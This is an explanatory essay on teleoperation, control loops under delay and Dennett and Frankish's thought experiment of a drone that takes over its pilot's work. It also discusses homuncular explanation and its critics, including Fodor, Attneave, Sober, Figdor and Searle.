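# Whether transferring a human operator's control to a machine makes a teleoperated system autonomous

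## Control, feedback and remote operation

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance through a link that carries sensor data to the operator and commands to the machine. People use it to disarm bombs, operate on patients through small incisions, repair live power lines and fly drones. It began in the nuclear laboratories of the 1940s and 1950s, where Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. Operators controlled his first arms with an array of on–off switches, which was slow and awkward. Goertz then linked pairs of arms with gears and cables so that the far arm followed the movement of the operator's hand. He later saw that electrical signals could replace the cables and let the operator sit much further away.

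*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016), the handbook chapter from which this history comes, describes the arrangement this way: "In essence, the brain is removed or distant from the body." The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish explored what would happen if the brain's share of the work moved into the body, in a thought experiment about a drone that takes over its pilot's work piece by piece. Knowing what the pilot contributed helps in judging what such a machine would gain.

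### One turn of the loop

Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, lists the parts of a remotely operated system. The operator has a display and a set of controls. The machine has sensors, effectors (the motors, rotors or grippers that act on the world), a power supply and its own control electronics. A communication link connects the two.

Suppose a pilot wants to hold a drone above a bridge, with its camera facing north. A gust pushes the drone two metres east. The radio link carries the camera's picture down to the pilot's screen, where the bridge slides to the left. The pilot compares the picture with where the drone should be and pushes the stick left. The handset turns the stick's position into a number and sends it over the link to the drone, whose electronics turn it into rotor speeds. The drone moves west, the camera picks up the new view, and the cycle repeats.

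Engineers call the returning information feedback. Feedback is information about an action's effect that reaches whatever produced the action in time to shape the next one. A controller is whatever uses feedback about a process to adjust that process towards a goal. In this loop, the pilot is the controller of the drone's position, and the control is remote because the pilot is somewhere else.

The more ways a machine can move, the more there is to control. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, gives the example of a drone, which can move right and left, move up and down, yaw, pitch and roll. Each of these is a degree of freedom, and the remote control needs a button, knob or joystick for each one the operator is to control. Any degree of freedom without one is out of control. He makes the same point about minds in an interview with Tufts Now (2020), saying that consciousness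 is for control.

Operators rarely control every degree of freedom directly. Frosch, in *Robots, People, and Navies*, describes how fly-by-wire works in the space shuttle and some military aircraft. A computer interprets the movement of the stick as what the pilot wants, combines it with data from the craft's sensors, and works out which control surfaces or jets to use. The pilot, Frosch says, "does not directly control anything". An ordinary drone also has two layers of control. A fast loop on board keeps it level, making corrections many times a second, and a slower loop through the pilot keeps it in position. So even a machine that everyone would call remotely controlled has some local control, meaning control by a controller inside it.

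Writers differ on how much of this the word teleoperation covers. Goodrich (2013) quotes a classic definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that requires the person's control to be "direct and continuous". The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) includes any robot that a human operator controls at a distance, however much the robot does for itself. The wider usage suits this report's question better, because a system can still count as teleoperated when the machine takes on more of the work.

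### Causing and controlling

Feedback matters because causing a movement is not enough to control it, as Dennett argued in "Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation", the Romanell lecture he gave to the American Philosophical Association in Chicago on 28 February 2020. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight, and may have aimed perfectly, but the bullet is out of control once it leaves the barrel. If the target steps aside, the bullet still goes to where the target was. A guided missile also leaves its launcher for good, but its course remains under control because something keeps correcting it. A remotely controlled drone stays under its pilot's control for the whole flight, even if the pilot never comes near it.

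The shot determines the bullet's flight at least as strictly as the stick determines the drone's movements, but the bullet has no controller that can monitor its flight and correct it. Dennett had used remote control and ballistic trajectories to make the same point a year earlier, in the Amherst lecture on free will. If control requires feedback, the distant past does not control anyone, however completely it caused them, because information about what they do never reaches it.

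Dennett uses this sense of control to define autonomy as "non-remote control, local or internal control". An autonomous thing has its controller inside it, whereas the drone's controller is outside it and the bullet is not under control at all.

The definition needs two qualifications. First, a controller need not control every cause that acts on the thing it controls. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, which takes the point from Dennett's *Elbow Room*, gives the example of a footballer who allows for the wind, or even exploits it, and scores from a free kick. The player controls the kick without controlling the wind. Similarly, a gust does not take control of a drone away from its pilot, provided the pilot can still correct for it. Wheeler's second qualification is that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by arranging the circumstances to which its own mechanisms respond. A drone that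 holds its position by satellite signals has local control of its position, but someone who feeds it false signals can move it at will without touching its motors or command link.

Even simple devices meet the definition. Wheeler mentions the Watt governor, which is mounted on a steam engine and regulates the engine's speed by adjusting the steam as the speed changes. The speed is therefore under local control in exactly Dennett's sense, but nobody credits a steam engine with a will. The controller's location doesn't determine how much it can do or whose goal it serves.

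### What delay does to a controller

Engineers have their own reasons for moving control on board, which have nothing to do with free will. A small model shows the main one. Let e(t) be the distance in metres between the drone and the spot where it should hover, at step t. A steady wind pushes it w = 10 metres further off at every step. The controller answers with a correction proportional to the error it sees, and it sees the error as it was d steps ago:

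e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d) + w

The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. With k = 0 there is no feedback, and a drone that starts on its spot is 100 metres away after ten steps. With k = 0.5 and no delay, the error climbs towards w/k = 20 metres and levels off, because at 20 metres each correction (half of 20) cancels the wind. The next case adds a delay of three steps and changes nothing else.

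| Step | No feedback | k = 0.5, no delay | k = 0.5, delay of 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 19.8 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 20.0 | 5 |
| 12 | 120 | 20.0 | −10 |
| 19 | 190 | 20.0 | 55.6 |
| 26 | 260 | 20.0 | −21.9 |
| 33 | 330 | 20.0 | 68.7 |

The delayed drone swings from one side of its spot to the other, and the swings grow, even though each command is a sensible response to what the operator can see. At step 10 the drone is only 5 metres off, but the operator sees the picture from step 7, when it was 40 metres off, and so orders a correction of 20 metres. The drone overshoots, and the operator sees the overshoot late as well.

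The largest gain that avoids this is k = 2·sin(π/(4d+2)), found by solving the equation for a swing that neither grows nor dies away. With no delay the limit is 2. One step of delay lowers it to 1, three steps to about 0.445, and seven steps to about 0.21. The operator with the three-step delay had a gain of 0.5, slightly above the limit, and could restore stability by correcting less strongly. However, a lower gain leaves a larger error, because the error settles at w/k. To avoid overshooting at that delay, k must be no more than about 0.105, and the drone then comes to rest about 95 metres from where it should be. An onboard controller with no delay could use k = 1 and hold the drone 10 metres from that position.

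A better controller could detect that the wind is steady and compensate for it in advance, which would remove the standing error. It could not respond to a new gust until data about the gust arrived. In the model, the drone drifts 40 metres before the first correction takes effect, compared with 10 metres without the delay, and more skilled control from the ground would not reduce either distance.

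Losing the link is worse, because if the connection fails when the drone is 20 metres away and nothing on board takes over, k drops to zero and the drone is 120 metres away ten steps later.

Niemeyer and colleagues report a delay of about 20 milliseconds for ROKVISS, a German robot arm outside the International Space Station with a direct link to its ground station. This was short enough for the operator to feel the forces on the arm. For ROTEX, a robot that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993, the round trip took six to seven seconds, so its engineers had to leave force feedback out of the control loop. Varying delays and lost data can also destabilise force-feedback loops. The National Research Council points out that components that are stable on their own may become unstable when connected.

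### Between the joystick and no operator at all

The remedy is to run the fast control loops inside the machine and leave the operator the decisions that can wait. Niemeyer and colleagues place the ways of dividing control on a spectrum. Direct control, in which the operator specifies every movement, is at one end. In shared control, the machine helps control the movement. A surgical robot might track the heartbeat and move its instruments with it, so that the surgeon can work as though the heart were still. Software may also hold the operator's hand to a permitted path, as a ruler helps someone draw a straight line.

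In supervisory control, at the far end of the range, the person sets goals and the machine executes them. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, comparing the operator to a manager who gives staff high-level instructions and receives summaries back. In Sheridan's account, the operator programs the computer from time to time and receives information from it continually, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. The rovers on Mars work this way because signals take minutes to reach them. A person on Earth chooses where the rover should go, and the rover finds its way there. ROTEX used a more elaborate version. Operators rehearsed a task in a simulation without delay, adjusted the task until it worked, and then sent it up for the robot to carry out using its own sensor readings.

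Delay is a strong reason to move the steering on board but a weak reason to move the choice of destination, since an operator who picks one destination a day loses little by waiting twenty minutes for an answer. A link that may fail altogether is a stronger reason to move that choice, because a machine without a link gets no new goals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the expected military use of autonomous weapons is in places where communications are poor or an enemy has cut them off.

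Terms for the person's role in debates about weapons are now used for other machines too. Human Rights Watch distinguishes three kinds of weapon. Those with a human in the loop select targets and use force only on a human command. Those with a human on the loop do both while supervised by an operator who can override them. Those with a human out of the loop do both without human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these terms to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons of US policy.

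The model above gives a reason for caution about the middle position, because an operator on the loop can stop an action only before the machine completes it. If the machine completes an action in two steps and news of it takes three steps to reach the operator, the operator is permitted to override the action but cannot do so in time.

These terms also do not match Dennett's definition. Some guided missiles are "fire and forget", meaning that after launch they need nothing more from the person who fired them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) lists them as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a human selected the target. But if such a missile steers by its own sensors, its flight is controlled locally, and by Dennett's definition that part of its behaviour is autonomous. Both descriptions are correct, because the *Primer* classifies the missile by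 who chose the goal and Dennett's definition classifies it by where the corrections come from. A transfer of control can change the source of the corrections without changing who chose the goal.

Converting a teleoperated system into an autonomous one, or the reverse, need not change the machinery much. The National Research Council observes that any robot arm can become a telerobot if someone connects it to a suitable hand controller. To make a teleoperated system autonomous, engineers have to replace the operator, and studying what the operator does may teach them part of what a robot would need to work without one.

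A homunculus is an imagined inner agent that watches, decides and gives commands, and so already has the abilities that a theory of the mind ought to explain. In Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, Dennett's example is a scene from the film *Men in Black* in which a corpse's face opens to reveal a little green man in a control room. A drone's pilot looks much like a homunculus, since the pilot sits at a screen and sees and decides for a body that can do neither. But the pilot is real, and anyone can study what the pilot does.

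## Dennett and Frankish's drone

Dennett and Frankish were still working out their thought experiment in 2019. They gave a joint talk about it on 8 May at a symposium on human and artificial autonomy at the University of Reading. Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher who spoke after them, wrote a short report on the event. On 17 October, Dennett introduced the drone in his Amherst lecture but left the full version for another occasion. Frankish published an extended version in 2026 as "The Emancipation of the Drone", which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists in the journal *Philosophical Psychology*.

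In the lecture, Dennett also spoke of emancipating the drone. He and Frankish hoped to learn from the process what autonomy and consciousness consist of.

### The control panel and the Cartesian Theater

Dennett and Frankish start with a piloted drone because its control panel resembles what Dennett called the Cartesian Theater in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), a central place in the brain where everything the senses deliver comes together, as if on a screen, for a homunculus to watch. Dennett thinks no such place exists. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that an immaterial soul interacts with the body at the pineal gland. Dennett was criticizing modern theorists who reject the soul but still assume there is such a place. The name may be unfair to Descartes, who wrote that he was not merely present in his body as a sailor is in a ship.

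The theatre leads to an infinite regress. Its witness has to see the screen, and if seeing requires an inner screen and someone to watch it, the witness needs another screen and another witness inside, and so on. Many neuroscientists say they reject the theatre, but Dennett told Shevlin that some of them still have "at best the theory of television, not vision". A camera, a link and a screen can carry a picture without anything seeing it.

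A piloted drone has a real Cartesian theatre. Dennett (2019) calls the remote control panel "a perfect stand-in" for it, with buttons to push, a screen to look at and audio to listen to. There is no endless series of witnesses, because the viewer is a person with eyes and a brain. For the same reason, the panel doesn't explain how anyone sees. The pilot still does all the recognising and deciding, and the thought experiment moves that work on board the drone.

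Moving the operator's control into the drone does not mean putting a smaller pilot or the control panel inside it. A smaller pilot would only make it a crewed aircraft. Dennett told Shevlin that we are the pilots of our bodies, but that our cockpit has no screen and needs no buttons, because we have no fingers in there to push them. Various brain processes share the work that a pilot in the head would do. Similarly, once software on the drone sorts the camera's signal into rocks, trees and people, the drone doesn't need to display the signal as a picture.

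### Four drones and a lost hiker

The Reading talk took the drone through four stages: the Recogniser, the Regulator, the Reporter and the Ruminator. Bortolotti's report lists parts and abilities but doesn't follow one task through them, so this section uses the example of the drone searching a valley for a lost hiker.

At the start, the pilot does nearly everything. The pilot notices a patch of orange, decides whether it is a jacket or a tent, lowers the drone for a closer look, watches the battery and keeps the rescue team informed. When nothing turns up, the pilot wonders whether the hiker followed the river.

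The Recogniser is a drone with sensors, a hierarchy of feature detectors and a set of controllers. According to Bortolotti, each controller's output depends on the combination and strength of its several inputs, and the outputs compete to control the effectors. Engineers send the drone out, review its performance and tune it.

Here is an example of how the competition could work, with invented numbers. A heat detector and a colour detector each give a reading between 0 and 1, and the output of the controller for approaching is their average. The output of the controller for flying home is 1 minus the battery's charge, so it rises as the battery drains. The drone passes over a hiker in a green jacket, who gives a heat reading of 0.9 and a colour reading of 0.2, so the output for approaching is 0.55. With the battery at 60 per cent, the output for flying home is only 0.4, and the drone goes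 down to look. At 40 per cent, the output for flying home is 0.6, and the drone flies home instead.

Engineers who reviewed that flight might give heat four times the weight of colour. The output for approaching would then be 0.76, and the drone would stay until its charge fell below 24 per cent. Suppose the next hiker is lying under a foil blanket, which hides most of the body's heat, and both readings are 0.1. Any weighted average of them is also 0.1, so changing the weights would not help. The drone needs a foil detector but cannot add one, because its architecture is fixed.

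Dennett and Frankish nevertheless held that the Recogniser has a manifest image, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's term for the world as it appears to the people living in it. This drone's manifest image contains warm things and orange things, but no foil blankets. They also held that the drone has reasons for what it does, some of which engineers designed and some of which evolved.

A system can have a reason in this sense without knowing it. In the interview with Shevlin, Dennett describes a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do so, because it will then get all the food, but it does not understand that reason. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. Similarly, the Recogniser flies home on a low battery because a drone with a flat battery crashes, though nothing on board represents that fact.

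The next drone, the Regulator, can develop skills that its engineers did not give it. It has generators, which produce new detectors and controllers, and a response monitor, which presumably tracks what the drone does in response to what it detects and how things turn out.

Suppose the rescue team finds the hiker under the foil an hour after the drone flew over that spot, and enters the location. The generator can then test new detectors on the stored camera data. It keeps one that responds to a glint at that spot and to little else in the valley. It also produces a controller that circles such glints to view them from several sides. On the next search, the drone finds foil blankets.

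However, the Regulator still cannot report what it has detected, so the team sees it circling and has to guess why. The drone can use the monitor's information only to change its own machinery.

**The Reporter.** Bortolotti says little about this stage except that the complexity increases. The name suggests a drone that can communicate what it recognises, and Dennett's other work from the time suggests why that would matter. In *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, the abstracts of two lectures he gave in Nijmegen, Dennett (2018) asks whether an agent that notices something can also notice that it is noticing it. He thinks language plays a large part in this, because labels hold attention on a thing and so make more sophisticated noticing possible. He adds that our ability to tell others and ourselves what we are experiencing does much to shape the experience.

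On this reading, the Reporter can tell the team that there may be a person under foil on the north bank and that its battery will force it to leave in four minutes. If someone asks how reliable the sighting is, the drone can't answer by collecting more data about the valley. It has to consult its own monitor and report how strongly its detectors responded. Dennett thinks people often learn about themselves in a similar way. He told Shevlin that one can ask oneself a question and see what one says.

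A Reporter would also need someone to report to and a shared vocabulary. Dennett told Tufts Now that children acquire many features of consciousness from culture as they grow up, along with language. If he is right, engineers could not complete this stage by adding parts to a drone and leaving it alone. Even at this stage, the drone answers the team's questions without using its own reports or asking itself anything.

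The last drone, the Ruminator, interprets the signals it has generated. In Bortolotti's summary, it becomes conscious of its manifest image by representing that image. The representations become salient, trigger associations and carry information about the drone's own reactions.

If the Ruminator finds the foil blanket with nobody underneath, it produces the same message a Reporter would send, but also takes the message as an input. The message brings up the record of an earlier search, in which a walker left a shelter and followed the water downhill. The drone also has information about its own reactions, including that the controller for flying home will take over in four minutes. It therefore goes to the nearest bend downstream and leaves the farther one for another flight. A Regulator might arrive at the same policy after several failed searches, whereas the Ruminator can compare the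 options before trying either.

Frankish's short story *Future AI in the therapist's chair* (2023) describes a similar ability and its use. An artificial person named Eliza tells her therapist that a banana has a yellow quality for her, beyond the wavelength her sensors measure. The therapist explains that Eliza's makers gave her systems that monitor her internal responses so that she could anticipate how things would affect her, plan ahead and warn others. Those systems track only the overall shape of a response, as one might describe a tree shaking in the wind without following every leaf. Because Eliza has no access to the detail, she can describe the response only as a feel.

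The story illustrates illusionism, the theory that the private inner world of qualities is a kind of illusion produced by self-monitoring. Anyone who thinks experience is more than this will say that the Ruminator represents its world without being conscious of it. That dispute matters much more for what the drone shows about consciousness than for what it shows about autonomy. In the Nijmegen abstracts, Dennett says that bacteria, oak trees and ants have simple autonomy, which requires sensitivity to what the surroundings offer but nothing like consciousness.

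By that standard, the Recogniser is autonomous to some degree, and the later drones also control their own skills, what they tell people and what they think about. None of the four stages gives the drone a reason to care about the hiker. The Ruminator can find a better way to search, but someone still gave it the job of searching.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for calling the emancipated drone autonomous, as reconstructed from the talk and the lecture, has four premises. The table lists each premise with a difficulty that would undermine it.

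| Premise | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1. The pilot's contribution to the flight is a set of control functions. | The pilot may also contribute understanding or experience, which a list of control functions leaves out. |
| 2. Mechanisms on board can perform each of these functions. | Splitting the pilot's job into simpler jobs may always leave one that needs intelligence, and software that copies a pilot may fail where the pilot would have coped. |
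| 3. When mechanisms on board perform all of them, no other agent controls the drone. | The designers may still control it through the goals they built into it. |
| 4. A system that controls itself, and that no other agent controls, is autonomous. | Autonomy may also require aims of one's own, and being responsible for harm may require more again. |

The conclusion is that the drone is autonomous. The four stages mainly support the second premise, since each describes machinery that could take over some of the pilot's work. They offer less support for the claim that the pilot contributes only control, which Dennett and Frankish more or less assume.

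Dennett and Frankish offer hardly any support for the definition of autonomy, and a lot depends on it. If local control is enough, the drone becomes autonomous at the first stage, without needing the other three. If autonomy requires something that only the Ruminator has, they have to say in the definition what that is.

### Removing the pilot

If a drone with no onboard controller loses its radio link, it drifts into the trees. No other agent controls it then, but it does not control itself either. The same is true of the bullet in Dennett's lecture. The argument therefore depends on something on board doing what the pilot did, not just on the pilot's absence.

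Real drones already do part of what Dennett and Frankish describe. According to the educational website Robotics Through Science Fiction, drones often lose communications without falling out of the sky. If the operator lets go of the controls, the drone hovers, and if the link fails, it usually flies home automatically.

Suppose the rescue team's drone loses its link and hovers. It still controls its position, perhaps better than the pilot did. But nothing on board compares the places it has searched with the places the hiker might be, so the search is no longer controlled. The drone could hover above the wrong hillside until its battery ran out. Flying home instead would save the drone, but the search would still have stopped.

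It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a drone controls itself without saying what it would be controlling. The premise needs a stronger form that requires an onboard controller for everything the pilot controlled. The Recogniser meets this condition for its position and battery, but meets it for the search only when the hiker is someone its detectors can pick up.

Even the stronger form leaves something out, because the new abilities add degrees of freedom that also need control. A Regulator can change its own detectors for the worse. For example, it might produce a glint detector that responds to every wet rock, and then keep circling wet rocks. The pilot never had to prevent this, because the piloted drone had no detectors it could change.

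The Ruminator has the similar but harder problem of deciding what to think about. In the Nijmegen abstracts, Dennett says that people face this question at every moment, that the possibilities are vast, and that the problem of controlling them all "is never really solved". The brain has no "Boss Neuron" to decide, so shifting coalitions of neural circuits have to compete over the choice.

While a person flew the drone, the pilot's brain controlled the pilot's own attention, and none of this showed in the movements of the stick. Engineers who listed the pilot's functions by watching the controls would miss it, and might build a drone that kept reviewing old searches while the hiker froze. The first premise can support the third only if its list of functions includes this control of attention.

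The premise is also that no one else controls the drone, which is open to the objection about designers. Dennett's view of parents suggests how he would have answered. Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) quotes him as saying that parents launch their children, who are then autonomous and no longer guided missiles. But people who had no part in making the drone might also take control of it, and Dennett's argument about free will is largely about how an agent can prevent that.

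### The puppet and its strings

In the abstract of the Amherst lecture, Dennett describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and says it does not depend on whether determinism is true. Control requires feedback, and chance adds nothing to that. If an engineer gave the Recogniser a part that reversed one command in ten at random, the drone would be harder to predict and would have less control over where it went.

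A machine can be autonomous without having free will. In *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Dennett defined free will as "the moral competence of an autonomous agent" and said that there are many degrees of autonomy. An ant has some autonomy but no moral competence. The same is true of the Recogniser and probably of the Regulator.

The best-known objection to this kind of view comes from the writer Sam Harris, who thinks free will is an illusion. Harris argues that if causes outside our control gave us all our wishes, we are puppets, even if we are happy to act on those wishes. Dennett quotes Harris's mocking summary of his opponents' position, "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings," and replies that it is correct.

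The reply depends on the difference between causing and controlling. Everyone has strings, if strings are the causes that connect what we perceive and want with what we do. A puppet also has a puppeteer, who watches how it moves and pulls the strings to suit a purpose. The danger for a free agent is that somebody will take hold of the strings. For Dennett, loving your strings includes protecting them from anyone who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private.

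The search drone shows why privacy matters. Suppose a thief learns that the drone comes down to look at anything warm and orange, so the thief wraps a hot-water bottle in an orange jacket, leaves it in a clearing and waits with a net. As with false satellite signals, the drone's own controllers then steer it to where the thief wants it. The thief only needs to know how the drone will respond, and would otherwise have to guess.

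The Ruminator can protect itself better because it can represent its own tendency to approach and check whether someone is exploiting that tendency. But a manipulator also has more ways to influence it. A drone that draws conclusions from messages can be misled by a false message about the hiker's location, and one that can report its own reactions has to control who receives the reports.

Dennett thinks many people have inflated this need for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which would require that nothing determines what they do. In Big Think's *Daniel Dennett*, he explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who only wants to avoid losing should play at random, because the opponent will have no pattern to follow.

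If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices the pattern can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. Against a player who chooses at random, with an equal chance of each move, no strategy wins more often than it loses over the long run.

However, the moves do not have to be undetermined. A player could take them from a computer program that turns a secret starting number into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The starting number determines every move in advance, but as long as it stays secret, the opponent can do no better than against true chance. An opponent who learns both the number and the program can win every round. Secrecy therefore protects the player, and would do so equally well in a deterministic world.

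This is a good answer to the fear that determinism turns everyone into a puppet, but a weaker answer to the worry that someone else may have chosen the agent's aims. Privacy keeps later manipulators out without showing that the aims it protects were the agent's own to begin with. A person indoctrinated by a cult may fiercely guard the cult's beliefs against outsiders, and a drone with good security protects whatever goal its software contains.

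Hiding the drone's reasoning also keeps out people with a legitimate interest in controlling it. Dennett knew this, and he did not want anyone to build the artificial agents that his thought experiment leads towards. He told Shevlin in June 2019 that his motto was "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues", because we can control tools but not colleagues. A rescue team would presumably want a drone that hid its reasoning from thieves but let the team read and change it. That drone would be a smart tool that its owners could still control.

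## Explaining the operator by simpler parts

The argument for the emancipated drone requires mechanisms that can do everything the pilot did. If an engineer just drew a box labeled "pilot" on the plan and connected it to the camera and the rotors, the box would contain every ability the plan has to explain.

### The regress and two ways to stop it

The regress of witnesses in the Cartesian theatre also arises for reasoning and deciding. Principia Cybernetica Web shows this by picturing the mind as a control centre that issues directions to pilots. If the control centre reasons as a person does, someone still has to explain how it reasons.

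The regress depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person does something intelligent because an agent inside the person does the same thing. The second is that whatever does that thing must have such an agent inside it. Rejecting only the second ends the regress but leaves an inner agent with all the person's ability, which is still unexplained. It is better to reject the first and explain the person's ability by inner agents that each do less than the person does.

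The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this approach in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), which tells a comic story about tying a shoe. A little man in the head fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library. He reads the first instruction and pushes the matching button on a control panel, and a system of wheels, levers and hydraulics moves the left hand to the lace. He carries on until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

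Fodor explained tying a shoe by the instructions, which set out the steps involved. The little man was only a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for abilities that psychologists could not yet describe. Fodor also considered giving him staff, such as a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces whom he could ring. The foreman's workers would search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. Each of these jobs is much smaller than tying a shoe. Stich and Nichols think Fodor's paper may be the earliest philosophical account of how skills can be explained by knowledge that the agent cannot consciously consult.

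The psychologist Fred Attneave had already explained in 1961 why dividing the work helps. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes him as saying that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Attneave thought there could even be homunculi inside homunculi, provided each had some function that the one inside it lacked.

Suppose the pilot has twelve functions, and each homunculus has at least one fewer than the one around it. The series must then end, with at most eleven homunculi inside the pilot. But it might not end in something simple, because the innermost homunculus might still have the function of understanding what the camera shows.

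In Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, Dennett recalls that his first book dismissed the idea of replacing the little man with a committee, which seemed to make matters worse. He later saw that a committee is progress if each member does only part of the job. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes the passage from *Brainstorms* (1978) in which he explained how this works. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides it into subsystems, such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of these into less clever ones. Eventually the subsystems need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them.

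The philosopher William Lycan developed the same idea, describing a person as a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the person. He thought purpose faded gradually from higher levels to lower ones, with no exact level at which a part stopped having a job and became a mere mechanism. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, such theories require the parts' abilities to be different from and simpler than the ability being explained, and the splitting to continue until no part needs intelligence.

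Nizami thinks Attneave and Dennett both failed. He argues that when one controller contains another, both have the same responsibilities, so the inner one's load is never smaller. He adds that nested homunculi made of neurons would require neurons to sit inside other neurons, which they do not. But the parts of a job need not be physically inside one another. And although a manager who hands over the accounts is still responsible for them, someone else now does the sums, and an explanation of how the accounts get done needs to cover only that person. Nizami's deeper complaint is that parts that are not about anything cannot add up to a mind that is about the world. John Searle developed a similar objection in more detail.

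### Splitting the search pilot

The pilot looking for the lost hiker has at least four jobs, each of which divides into simpler ones.

| Part | Job | Simpler jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Chooses where to search next | Keep a list of searched squares; store a probability for each of the others; pick the largest |
| Spotter | Finds people in the camera picture | Detect edges; measure shapes; match them to the size of a person |
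| Risk judge | Blocks dangerous moves | Measure the distance to the nearest rock and the charge needed to fly home; compare each with a limit |
| Stick handler | Turns the chosen move into motor commands | Measure the error in position; multiply it by the gain |

These parts can conflict. The spotter may request a lower pass over a gully when the navigator's next square is across the river, and the risk judge may block the descent. A fixed order of priority can settle such conflicts. A block from the risk judge always stands, and otherwise a request from the spotter overrides the navigator's plan. This is cruder than a pilot's judgement, since it would keep the drone out of the gully even if the hiker were drowning there. But adding a captain able to weigh all of this would bring back the pilot that the simpler parts are meant to explain.

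The spotter shows how the splitting ends. Suppose the camera points straight down and each pixel covers a square of ground ten centimetres across. One row of the picture has these brightness values:

40, 42, 41, 90, 92, 91, 93, 90, 43, 41

The edge detector subtracts each value from the next and signals an edge if the difference is more than 30 in either direction. It finds a rise of 49 after the third pixel and a fall of 47 after the eighth, and no other difference is larger than 3. A bright strip five pixels wide, or 50 centimetres, lies between the two edges.

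The shape detector counts how many neighbouring rows have a strip in roughly the same place. If it counts 17, the strip is 1.7 metres long. The match detector then signals a possible person if the width is between 4 and 8 pixels and the length between 14 and 20.

The operator's task consists of counting, subtracting and checking whether one number is larger than another. Counting is adding one repeatedly. A cheap electronic component called a comparator can do the checking, because its output voltage goes high when its first input is above its second. We can explain how it does this without supposing there is a little man inside it.

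This spotter would also signal a fallen log of the right size. Engineers could add a heat reading to rule out logs, but a cold hiker under a foil blanket might then fail the test too. Adding a box labelled "check that it is really a person" would leave the plan unfinished, however many simple boxes surround it, because that one box would still have to solve the whole original problem.

The risk judge has a less obvious gap, which is that it applies a decision about acceptable risk without having made it. If its limit is five metres from the nearest rock, for example, someone had to decide that a closer look at a possible hiker was worth risking the drone at six metres but not at four.

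If engineers can break an ability down completely into simpler parts, they have shown that it does not require an unexplained agent, though not that people exercise it in the same way. A human pilot probably doesn't recognise a body on the ground by measuring strips of pixels. This difference would be a serious fault in a theory of human pilots but not in a drone, because the argument requires only some mechanism that does the pilot's job.

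Even if an agent consists entirely of simple parts, it doesn't follow that anything made of such parts is an agent. A crate of comparators is not an agent, and presumably neither is a factory alarm system with as many comparators as the drone. Searle's thought experiment about a man inside a robot and Ned Block's about a body run by a whole nation are both attempts to describe a system that has no mind even though every part does its job.

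### Whether the parts must be less clever

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, asked what was wrong with clever homunculi. Other sciences allow an ability to be explained by something inside the system that has the same ability. An animal may digest its food partly because a parasite in its gut digests it. If surgeons found clever little men in someone's head, the men would help explain how that person avoided walking into walls.

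According to Sober, a clever homunculus can explain a particular event but not the ability involved. If a mechanic opened the drone and found a tiny pilot, this would explain why the drone went down to look at an orange patch last Tuesday, but not what looking is, because the pilot also looks.

Figdor goes further and denies that it is a fallacy to attribute the same ability to the parts as to the whole. Her examples include a machine that lifts boxes because the camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. Rotation is not mysterious in a planet, a dancer or an atomic nucleus, because we are familiar with it and have equations that distinguish it from other motions. In psychology, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a mathematical model of learning in 1981 in which the learner predicts what comes next. They meant it for people and dogs, but suggested that it might also apply to groups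 of neurons. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate real patterns of neural activity.

The drone could be another example. The electronics for each rotor might hold the rotor's speed by the same rule that holds the drone's position, with a correction proportional to the error. The part then does the same kind of thing as the whole, but nothing is left unexplained, because the rule specifies exactly how to correct an error. Figdor seems right about such cases. They loosen Dennett's rule without undermining its purpose, which is to keep the explanation of an ability from ending with another agent that has it. Where nobody has a formula as good as the one for rotation, it still makes sense to split the ability into simpler ones.

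### Searle's interpreter

John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that Dennett's method never removes the last homunculus. His example is a computer that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top can multiply. A less clever one below it can only add, others below that can only convert numbers into binary notation, and the lowest can handle only zeros and ones. But Searle argued that no voltage is a zero or a one by nature. Somebody outside the series has to interpret it that way. An ordinary computer has a user to do this, but the brain does not.

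The function a logic gate computes depends on how its voltages are interpreted as well as on its physical workings. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

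Searle claimed that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer.

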